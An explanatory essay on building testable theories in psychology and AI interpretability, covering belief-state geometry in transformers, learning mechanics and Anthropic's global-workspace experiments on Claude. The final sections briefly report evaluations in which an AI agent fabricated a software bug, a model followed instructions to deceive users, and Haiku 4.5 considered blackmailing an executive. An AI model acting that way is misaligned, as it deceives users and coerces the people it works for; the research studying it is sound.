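Theories of willpower started from weaker evidence. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people gave up sooner on a puzzle if they had just resisted eating cookies, and suggested that self-control draws on a limited resource. Researchers later proposed candidates for this resource, including blood sugar. But when 23 laboratories tested the effect together on more than 2,000 people in 2016, they found almost no sign of it, so the theories may have been explaining something that rarely happens.

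Iris van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio argued in 2021 that psychologists pay too much attention to effects of this kind. They would start with a capacity, such as understanding speech, and improve a theory of it on paper before testing it. Eronen and Bringmann blamed psychology's weak theories partly on a shortage of well-established effects, and would rather see more work on finding them. The history of physics gives their view some support. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that many physical laws, including those of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, began as regularities in data that nobody could yet explain.

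The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the answer depends on what needs explaining. We know without an experiment that people understand speech, so theorists can start explaining how they do it. For willpower, a large study in 1998 testing whether the effect was real might have prevented nearly two decades of theorising.

Research on language models needs the same preparation. Williams and colleagues recommend that, while looking for a model's mechanism, researchers also study its behaviour closely, including how it responds to unusual inputs and what pattern its mistakes follow. For example, knowing which sums a model gets wrong gives a researcher much more to explain than knowing that it "can add".

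### A mechanism precise enough to calculate with

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin used pizza to show why a theory should be written as a formal model. Many people assume that two 12-inch pizzas are more food than one 18-inch pizza. The area of a circle is π times the radius squared, so the two smaller pizzas cover about 226 square inches and the large one about 254. Someone who never did the calculation could believe in "ordering the most food" and keep ordering the two smaller pizzas.

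In psychology, the calculation can show that a theory explains more than it seems to. Borsboom and colleagues use the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006. It proposes that mental abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to learn to reason, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. Once two abilities have stopped growing, their levels *x*₁ and *x*₂ satisfy

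*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *mx*₂

*x*₂ = *K*₂ + *mx*₁

Here *K* is the level each ability would reach without help, and *m* is how much the abilities help each other. If *m* is 0.3 and both *K*s are 10, both abilities end up at about 14.3. If another child has a *K*₁ of 12, that child's first ability reaches 16.5 and the second reaches 14.9, although *K*₂ is still 10. Across many children, this produces Spearman's pattern, even though the model includes no general intelligence.

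Van Rooij and Baggio add that a brain has to be able to carry out the proposed mechanism. Suppose a theory holds that people compare every possible combination of their beliefs and keep the most consistent one. With 60 beliefs that could each be true or false, there are more than a billion billion combinations. Checking a billion of them every second would take about 36 years, so the theory would also have to explain what shortcut people use.

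However, being able to calculate precise predictions isn't enough. Anyone can calculate what Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices, predicts in a new experiment, but nobody has proposed that people make their choices by carrying out the same calculation.

### Rules for measuring what the theory mentions

Nobody can see a memory's "activation" in ACT-R, so the theory has a rule that converts it into something a stopwatch can measure:

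recall time = *F* × *e*^(−activation)

*F* is a constant that researchers estimate from data. If *F* is 1 second and someone encountered a fact once, 4 seconds ago, ACT-R's memory equation gives an activation of ln(½), so recalling it should take 2 seconds. If the person also encountered the fact 1 second ago, the activation is ln(1½) and recall should take 0.67 seconds. If an experiment showed that repetition made no difference, there would be a problem with the theory.

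Cognitive load theory, which is popular in education, has had more trouble with this. It holds that people learn badly when a lesson overloads their working memory, but also that the effort of learning creates a helpful kind of load. In 2010, Ton de Jong criticised researchers for deciding which kind was present after seeing the results. They could call the extra load of a harder lesson harmful if students learned less and helpful if they learned more. Without a separate way to measure the two kinds, either result fits the theory. Similarly, anyone who applies global workspace theory to a language model has to decide what counts as a "broadcast" inside it.

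Hu and colleagues base every claim about how a network works on measurement. They note that some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network produce convincing pictures that have little to do with what the network computes.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

Rescorla and Wagner's learning rule predicts that an animal can come to expect less food from a signal even though food has followed it every time, which most people would not have expected. Suppose a rat has learned that a light means one food pellet and, separately, that a tone means one food pellet, so each signal has an expected value of 1. The experimenter then presents both together, followed by a single pellet. On the first trial, the rat expects 2 pellets and gets 1, so the prediction error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, both values fall to 0.9, and after many more trials they settle at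 0.5. Experimenters confirmed in the 1970s that expectations do fall after this kind of training.

The same rule also made a prediction that failed. Under the rule, a signal that means "no food this time" acquires a negative value. If the rat then meets that signal by itself and gets no food, the result is better than expected, so the value should rise towards zero. Rescorla and a colleague reported in 1974 that it didn't. Psychologists still use the rule, but they know about this fault because the equation was precise enough to test. No experiment could reveal a fault of this kind in the free-energy principle, which Friston accepts is unfalsifiable.

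In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about the insides of networks should meet the same standard. They want these claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and think many current ones fall short. For example, a researcher might say that a feature makes a model refuse harmful requests. But changing the feature may also affect other behaviours, work on one prompt but fail on a similar one, or have the same effect as changing a different feature. If the researcher counts every success and excuses every failure, no experiment can show the claim is wrong. To make the claim falsifiable, the researcher would have to specify beforehand what the change will do, what it will leave alone and what result would count as a failure.

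Some methods already allow this. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained networks to grade arthritis in knee X-rays by first estimating signs that doctors recognise, such as a narrowed joint. If the grade depends on those estimates, a doctor who corrects a wrong one should get a more accurate grade. Lee and colleagues report that such corrections improved the results considerably. However, experts have to choose the signs in advance, so the method can't discover an unexpected mechanism, and the signs seldom carry over to another task.

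### Results that rule out rivals

A theory can pass a hard test that its rivals would pass too. Lee and colleagues imagine an English-to-Spanish translation model trained on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model write the masculine "el". The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would make the model biased, or men, which would be harmless. A sentence about a male nurse could settle the question, but no sentence from the training texts can, because every man in them is a doctor and every doctor is a man.

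Spearman's pattern is weak evidence for the same reason. He explained it by a general ability that contributes to every test, but mutualism, the theory that abilities help each other develop, explains it equally well without one. The theories differ in how they expect people to develop. If mutualism is right, someone with a large vocabulary should later improve faster at reasoning. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found this in 2017 when they twice tested 785 people aged 14 to 25. But they didn't change anyone's vocabulary, so something else could have caused the faster improvement.

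An intervention can distinguish rival explanations more clearly. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used one to test how the mice that had to wait before making a movement held their plan. The two sides of a mouse's brain might have held separate copies of the plan, a single plan that needed both sides, or copies that each side could use to restore the other's. The table shows the result expected in each case and what the researchers found.

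| | One side briefly silenced | Link between the sides cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate copies | Silenced side loses the plan | Each side keeps the plan |
| One shared plan | Both sides lose the plan | Neither side keeps the plan |
| Linked copies | Silenced side recovers the plan | Each side keeps the plan |
| Result | Silenced side recovered the plan | Each side kept the plan |

Only the hypothesis that the two sides hold linked copies of the plan fits both results. When the experimenters silenced both sides, the plan did not return. That fits all three hypotheses, but it counts against the possibility that another region had its own copy and was restoring the plan. Recording from the neurons without silencing them would not have separated these explanations, because the activity on both sides predicted the movement whichever explanation was correct.

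### A limit on where the theory applies

Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon restrict the drift-diffusion model to quick choices between two options, usually single decisions that take less than about a second and a half on average, so poor predictions of how people choose a house would not refute it.

Claims about features in language models often don't state where they apply. Lee and colleagues describe a feature that researchers linked to refusal using text formatted as a chat. That interpretation did not hold when the same model processed ordinary web text. The finding could still be useful to someone who only cares about chats, but they would need to know that it covered only chats.

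### From finding information to explaining a mechanism

These requirements apply to finished theories. Hu and colleagues focus more on how researchers get from a single finding to a theory of a mechanism, and they give five principles for doing so. First, researchers should treat their choice of what to study, whether neurons, features or something larger, as a guess that could be wrong. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists could still read information about a task from the activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron that individually responded to it.

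The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas illustrates the remaining principles. If researchers can read "Texas" from Claude's activations, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. In one study of human vision, scientists could tell what kind of object a person was seeing from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how the person would categorise it. With Claude, replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, which shows that the model was using the Texas features.

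Researchers then have to identify the part's causal role. The Texas features might supply the state to whatever looks up its capital, or they might make every Texan city more likely. Next, researchers work out the organisation, which is how the parts depend on each other, as when the Texas features and the "say a capital" features jointly lead to Austin. Finally, they look for what stays the same with other prompts, models or training runs. If the individual features change but the two-step organisation doesn't, the organisation is a better candidate for a general explanation.

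Hu and colleagues don't expect every study to cover all of this, or to follow a fixed order. The principles are mostly useful for judging how much of this a result establishes. Many findings about language models show that information is present, and a good number show that the model uses it. Far fewer determine what each part does and how the parts are organised.

### Predicting a network's activations before training it

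Most findings about the internals of language models came from people who observed something first and explained it afterwards. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead calculated what pattern a network's activations should form, then trained the network and checked whether the pattern appeared.

Their theory concerns text produced by a process with hidden states. For example, a machine might be in one of two states and print a letter at each step. In state 1 it prints A with probability 0.8, and in state 2 with probability 0.3. Otherwise it prints B. After each letter, it switches states with probability 0.1 and stays in the same state with probability 0.9. Someone who sees only the letters can't know which state the machine is in, but can work out how likely each state is.

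Suppose the observer starts out thinking that both states are equally likely and then sees an A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine was in state 1 is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

The machine may then have switched, so the probability that it is now in state 1 is

0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682

This number is the observer's belief state. It is all the observer needs from the past to predict the next letter, or any later one, as well as possible. After two letters, the belief is 0.781 for AA, 0.505 for BA, 0.404 for AB and 0.179 for BB. BA and AB give different beliefs because the more recent letter is better evidence of the current state.

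A network that predicts these letters perfectly must distinguish the four cases. Shai and colleagues made the stronger prediction that it would arrange them in its activations with the right spacing, so that in this example the four cases would fall along a line at 0.179, 0.404, 0.505 and 0.781. With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which one can draw as a point in a triangle. For the process they used, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

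They trained a small transformer on the letters alone, looked for the plane within the 64 dimensions of its residual stream that best matched the predicted points, and found the fractal there. A flexible enough search might find almost any shape, so they also shuffled which belief went with which sequence, and the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. When they chose the plane using only 20% of the data, the other 80% still formed the fractal.

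The network might have been storing only its prediction for the next letter. The two-state example can't distinguish this from storing the belief, because the probability of an A is always 0.3 plus half the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next letter but different ones for later letters. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between beliefs very well (an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and distances between next-letter predictions much less well (0.31). This time, the pattern was spread over several layers and didn't appear in any single one.

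Prediction doesn't mathematically require any of this neat spacing. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the 36-state task without it. So the experiment could really have failed, and its result is evidence about what training tends to produce.

### Where the belief theory failed and how it changed

The prediction didn't hold everywhere. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) looked at a one-layer transformer after attention but before the feed-forward network, and found a different fractal from the one predicted.

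They traced the difference to the way attention works. Exact updating processes one letter at a time, and each step depends on the previous result. Attention handles all the earlier letters at once and adds up their separate contributions. In the two-state example, an A in the latest position raises the belief by 0.182 from 0.5, and an A one place earlier would raise it by 0.145 by itself. Adding both to 0.5 gives 0.827, but the correct belief after AA is 0.781. In the trained network, the feed-forward step then moved the points close to their correct positions.

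Changing a theory after it fails can protect it from refutation. In this case, the revised theory also predicted how quickly the attention weights would shrink with distance and which vectors attention would add to the residual stream. Piotrowski and colleagues found that both predictions closely matched what they observed.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested two versions of the theory against each other. They combined five independent hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state, so that every token depended on all five. A network could track every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track the five processes separately, which takes only 10. Capturing 95% of the variation in the activations should take 135 dimensions if the network tracks combinations and 10 if it tracks the processes separately,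 and the measured number was 11.

When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, tracking the processes separately no longer gave the best predictions. The networks still tracked them separately early in training and used more dimensions only later. A theory that assumed networks always learn the best predictions directly would have been wrong about this early stage.

### Does the network use its beliefs?

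The 2024 study showed that belief states were present but did not test whether the network used them. Their presence can also be less informative than it seems. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on a four-state process and recovered the belief states from their activations with an *R*² of up to 0.93. Recovery worked about as well from an untrained network with random weights and from a simple record of the last four letters. Recent letters largely determine the belief states, so a researcher can compute those states from anything that preserves the letters.

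This means that recovering a belief isn't good evidence that the network learned to compute one. It doesn't undo the earlier result, since Shai and colleagues used different processes and saw the fractal sharpen during training. Abdullah X also swapped activations between sequences. When the letters gave clear clues to the hidden state, a swap from a sequence with a different inferred state changed the network's predictions much more than a swap from one with the same state. When the clues were poor, the difference almost vanished.

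Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, tested use more directly. They trained transformers with only 4,051 parameters on groups of three symbols, one standing for a cause and two for its effects. Each effect matched its cause with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, one effect makes the matching cause 80% likely, two effects that agree make it 94% likely, and two that disagree leave it at 50%. For one set of symbols, the networks were never trained to predict the cause from a pair of effects, but their predictions were still far better than a random baseline. Changing the networks' internal belief about the cause shifted their predictions as Bayes' rule requires.

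Nobody knows the hidden process behind real language, so nobody can calculate the beliefs in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's Gemma 2 9B for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and picked out 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did, for at least some of the text tested. One of the five, which seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person, also had the highest score when Levinson tried to steer the model with it, at 0.42 compared with 0.36 for the best of three groups of random features. Levinson rightly calls this preliminary, since there was no theory to predict which shape the search should find.

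### Is there a physics of learning?

Simon and colleagues propose a theory of how training shapes a network, rather than how a trained network answers a question. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how parameters change during training, much as mechanics describes how objects move. They say parts of it already exist, and their evidence includes simplified networks with exact solutions and patterns that recur in very different systems.

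One of the best-understood results concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Picture the model's error as a valley with its lowest point at the bottom. If the valley has curvature *k* and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by

1 − η*k*

When η is 0.1 and *k* is 15, this is −0.5, so each step lands on the other side, half as far away. When *k* is 25, it is −1.5, and the steps keep growing. This happens when the curvature is above 2/η, which is 20 here. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several networks using all the data at every step and found that the largest curvature typically rose to about 2/η and then stayed there.

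The simple formula explains why 2/η matters, but it suggests that training should break down just beyond that value. Alex Damian and colleagues later worked out why it usually doesn't. A real valley isn't perfectly regular, and the growing swings push the network towards places where the valley is less steep.

Scaling laws are better known. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, roughly in proportion to

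*N*^(−0.076)

At that rate, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by about 16%, given enough data and computing power. Other results help engineers directly. Greg Yang and colleagues showed how to choose a learning rate on a small network and use it on a much wider one, where testing many values would take a lot of computing power.

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli also applied this mathematics to psychology. In 2019 they showed that a simplified network learns broad distinctions, such as between plants and animals, before finer ones, such as between kinds of bird. Children tend to learn in the same order. The network learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the variation in what it has to learn.

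Learning mechanics does well on several of the requirements. Its laws are quantitative, other laboratories can check them with few resources, and one of its stated aims is to be explicit about its limits. Simon and colleagues also say that finding a benefit of finite network size that cannot be obtained any other way would refute one of its more general ideas, that finite networks are approximations to infinitely large ones.

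The main gap in the laws themselves is that many are still unexplained regularities. For example, nobody can reliably calculate a realistic model's scaling exponent before measuring it. The theory is also far from explaining a single answer. A scaling law predicts a model's average error over a huge amount of text, but not whether the model will say "Austin" or "Houston". Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, which is enough for gases because nobody minds where a particular molecule goes, but people do care about a model's particular answers.

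Simon and colleagues largely agree. They say learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of networks' behaviour to psychology. So their evidence supports the claim in their title if "deep learning" means training and its average results, but it gives much less reason to expect a theory of how a trained model reasons.

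### What if minds have no short theory?

Some researchers doubt that a compact theory of the mind exists. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote in 2019 that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He advised AI developers to stop looking for simple ways to describe those contents and to build systems that can discover the complexity themselves.

The rule "add *s*" gives the plural of most English nouns, but a full account of plurals must also list exceptions such as "mice", "oxen" and "sheep", because no rule covers them all. If most of what people know has to be listed item by item in this way, a complete theory of a person's thinking could be nearly as long as a description of the person's brain.

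In the same year, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested that learning might be easier to understand than what it produces. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of parameters. They conjectured that the brain's rules for development and learning may likewise be far simpler than an adult brain. If so, learning mechanics and theories like Rescorla and Wagner's would have better prospects than attempts to summarise how an adult decides whom to trust.

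It is hard to tell whether a short theory of cognition exists. Failing to find one doesn't show that there isn't one, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every object. Some trained networks have turned out to be simpler than they looked, such as one that learned to add on a 113-hour clock. But that task has a simple structure, and there is little reason to think that conversation does.

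A theory wouldn't have to be short to be testable. It could contain millions of facts and still make predictions that experiments could contradict. People would then need a computer to work out its predictions, much as they already do with a language model.

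## What happened when a theory of the human mind was tested on a language model?

Global workspace theory tries to explain why people can describe and reason with some of the information in their brains but not the rest. A large test in people, published in 2025, gave mixed results. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested the theory on Claude, where they could read and change any activation.

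### The theory and its signature in the brain

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain has many specialised processes, such as recognising faces or keeping the body upright, which run at the same time and mostly outside awareness. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all these processes. Someone who smells burning can say so, remember the toast and walk to the kitchen, because speech, memory and movement all have access to the same information.

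Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that neurons with long connections do the broadcasting. These neurons are especially dense in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The workspace can hold very little at once, which would explain why people counting basketball passes in a video often fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

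Their version of the theory also predicts "ignition". About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, brain activity should either grow suddenly and spread widely, in which case the person notices the stimulus, or die away. Suppose a sound is so faint that people hear it half the time. With ignition, the late brain response should be close to full strength on half the trials and close to zero on the others. If awareness came in degrees, the response might instead be about half strength on every trial. The average is the same either way, so researchers have to look at single trials. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2021 study by Claire Sergent and colleagues that did this and found two separate groups of responses near the threshold.

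### What the 2025 test found in people

The main rival in that test was neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. It holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect the important activity to be at the back of the cortex.

Supporters of both theories joined neutral researchers in an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each side. The plan appeared in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) and the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

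The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded brain activity with fMRI, with sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields, or with electrodes already inside some patients' skulls for medical reasons.

Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, because the person's conscious experience changed both times. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised as long as the picture was visible. The prefrontal cortex responded when pictures appeared but generally didn't ignite when they disappeared, and the synchrony at the back didn't last. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that insensitive recordings can't easily explain the missing ignition, since the same prefrontal sites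 responded strongly when the picture appeared, and other areas responded when it disappeared.

The collaboration declared no winner. Supporters of the workspace theory replied that people saw every picture clearly, so the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious perception, and that people may have paid little attention to a picture's disappearance. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed that activity at the back of the cortex lasted about as long as the picture, and suggested that the electrodes covered too little of the area to detect lasting synchrony. These replies may be right, but both sides made them after the results, having agreed to the tests beforehand. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in mice and non-human primates.

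### How the Jacobian lens works

Researchers usually count a person as conscious of something if the person can report it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore began by looking for patterns in Claude's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either next or later in the text. They call their tool the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate a table of numbers

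*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the residual stream at that layer and text position *t*, and *z*(*t*′) is the stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, which measures how much each number in *z* changes in response to a tiny change in each number in *h*. The average covers many pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of text.

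To read an activation *h*, they then compute

word probabilities = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

The model's own last steps are to rescale the vector ("norm"), score every token (*W*) and turn the scores into probabilities (softmax). The lens replaces all the layers between the activation and these steps with a single multiplication by *J*. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say.

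Averaging separates a word that the model could say in many situations from words that follow from it in only one. Suppose a nudge in a certain direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in each of four texts. Only one of the texts asks how many legs the animal has, and there the nudge also raises the score for "eight" by 0.8, so "eight" would rank first in that text. Averaged over all four texts, the increase is 0.4 for "spider" and only 0.2 for "eight".

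Two older tools do something similar. The logit lens applies the model's final steps directly to an earlier layer, as if *J* changed nothing, and often produces nonsense in the first half of the network. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer too early. On one question where the answer was "red" and the unspoken step was "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" first. (The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

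### What the J-space is

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction *v* at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations that one can build from a few of these directions:

*c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ

None of the amounts *c* may be negative, and *k* is usually no more than 25. The limit on *k* is necessary because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combining enough directions could produce almost any activation. For example, with a two-dimensional stream, three tokens and a *k* of 1, the J-space would be three lines running out from the centre, and most of the plane would lie outside it.

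In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-space part of an activation accounted for at most a tenth of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether this small part plays the role of a workspace, whose contents people can report, control and reason with.

### Swapping one silent thought for another

The researchers first tested report. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the model said it. They then measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", and swapped the two amounts. For example, amounts of 3 for "soccer" and 0.5 for "rugby" would become 0.5 and 3. Everything else stayed the same, but the model now said "rugby".

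This is hardly surprising, since they had built the lens from effects on the model's words. To test whether the lens had missed other patterns that would work just as well, they estimated the model's full representation of each concept by averaging activations, without using the lens. They split this representation into the part inside the J-space and the rest, then swapped each part separately at equal strength. They did much the same for the hidden step in two-step questions, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is".

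| | Part inside the J-space | The rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming an item: share of variance | 6–7% | about 93% |
| Naming an item: swap put the new item in the top five answers | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions: share of variance | 10–15% | 85–90% |
| Two-step questions: swap changed the answer as intended | 61% | 28% |

Even the 28% mostly depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the concept's J-space part at its original value, swapping the rest worked only 6% of the time. So the small part that the lens picks out has most of the effect on the model's answers to these questions.

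Swapping the lens's own directions gave similar results. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction in the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some of "eight", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

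The lens also showed arithmetic that the model never wrote down. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. The J-space contained "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, near the end.

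A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which a single swap of "France" for "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps were less reliable overall. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, they worked in 76 of 192 trials (40%), rising to 101 at double strength. They worked best with countries and poorly with number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

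### Which tasks bypass the J-space?

According to workspace theory, well-practised processes should be able to run without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages, none of which named the language it was written in. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

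In a related experiment, the model had to continue a text while keeping the lines about the same length. This requires keeping track of the number of characters, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not change where the model broke the line when it was only continuing the text.

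They then removed most of the J-space at once by deleting the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. With the heaviest version of this ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model did nearly as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review was positive, and finding an answer in a passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

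The apparent split between flexible and automatic thinking could partly be a split between hard and easy tasks, as with brain injuries. Most of the tasks the model could still do also ask it to recognise a right answer, while most of those it got worse at ask it to produce one. It got worse at trivia questions, even though they need little more than recalling a fact. The Spanish experiment is more convincing because the model needed the same fact, the language of the passage, in every version of the task.

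### How much fits, and does it ignite?

About 25 J-lens directions were typically active at once in the middle layers, but many of them belonged to the same idea. After reading the single word "shark", Sonnet 4.5 also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. When it read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words on a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them were present after the model had read only the first few. If a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared after a single colour.

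To look for ignition, the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries, *A* and *B*:

input = (1 − α) × *B* + α × *A*

They put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and raised α from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other at a threshold. Near the threshold, which country the model settled on varied with the sentence, much as a person may hear a faint sound on one trial and miss it on the next.

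The result is consistent with ignition but doesn't rule out other explanations. The jump appeared in the activation as a whole as well as in the J-space, although it became sharp somewhat sooner in the J-space. A network that recognises handwritten digits would probably also represent a blend of 3 and 8 as a blend in its early layers and settle on one digit in later layers, and nobody would say that it had a workspace.

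### Training what the model would say if interrupted

Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that if Claude reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then training that changes what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted.

The researchers took 10,000 tasks that Haiku 4.5 had partly completed, stopped each at a random point and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained the model only on its answers to these questions, which drew on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an AI agent had made up a software bug. In the other, it had instructions to deceive the user. The scores run from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

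| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics-related words removed from the J-space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting a made-up bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The prediction could have failed, and removing words such as "ethical" and "truth" undid most of the improvement in the first test. But a simpler explanation also fits. Writing thousands of paragraphs about honesty might make a model more honest whether or not it has a workspace. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda found the training interesting but thought several theories of how language models work could have suggested it.

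### What the lens misses, and two later versions

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in text, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of some lists, and they can't tell whether the first third of the network contains no reportable concepts or the lens fails to detect them. They also don't know what makes information enter the J-space, or how to predict which tasks will use it.

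The researchers tried two extensions of the original lens. For one, the template lens, Claude wrote passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of each word's passages. The template lens can show "photosynthesis", where the original lens shows only "phot". Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

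The oracle lens produces whole phrases, such as "blackmail him by revealing" in a scenario where Haiku 4.5 could blackmail an executive. After rescaling, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, but the lens requires training two more models, which takes much more compute.

### What the theory's own authors think

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark. They helped develop the theory, so they have an interest in its success, but their commentary also lists what Claude lacks. The brain's workspace stays active through loops between brain areas, and a transformer's layers have no such loops. Claude has no body and forms no lasting memories of a conversation. The theory also predicts a dedicated population of neurons, but the J-space uses the same neurons as the rest of the model's processing.

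They had not seen convincing evidence of ignition when they wrote their first draft. They asked for tests that raise the strength of a stimulus step by step, and Anthropic later added the experiment with blended countries. They also wanted to know whether one thought keeps another out, as it does in people. When the model had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance dropped only moderately.

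Other proposals come from tests that researchers use to detect consciousness in people. People can learn that a tone predicts a puff of air without noticing the connection if the two overlap, but they seem to need to be aware of the connection if a second or two separates them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a similar test for Claude in which the first word of a sequence predicts the last, so that a sequence beginning with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at this when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

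In the most informative of these tests, the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country this implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but when it was supposed to name a different one, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. A general loss of ability wouldn't explain why only the second task suffered. The impaired ability looks more like people's ability to hold back an automatic response, which depends on the prefrontal cortex.

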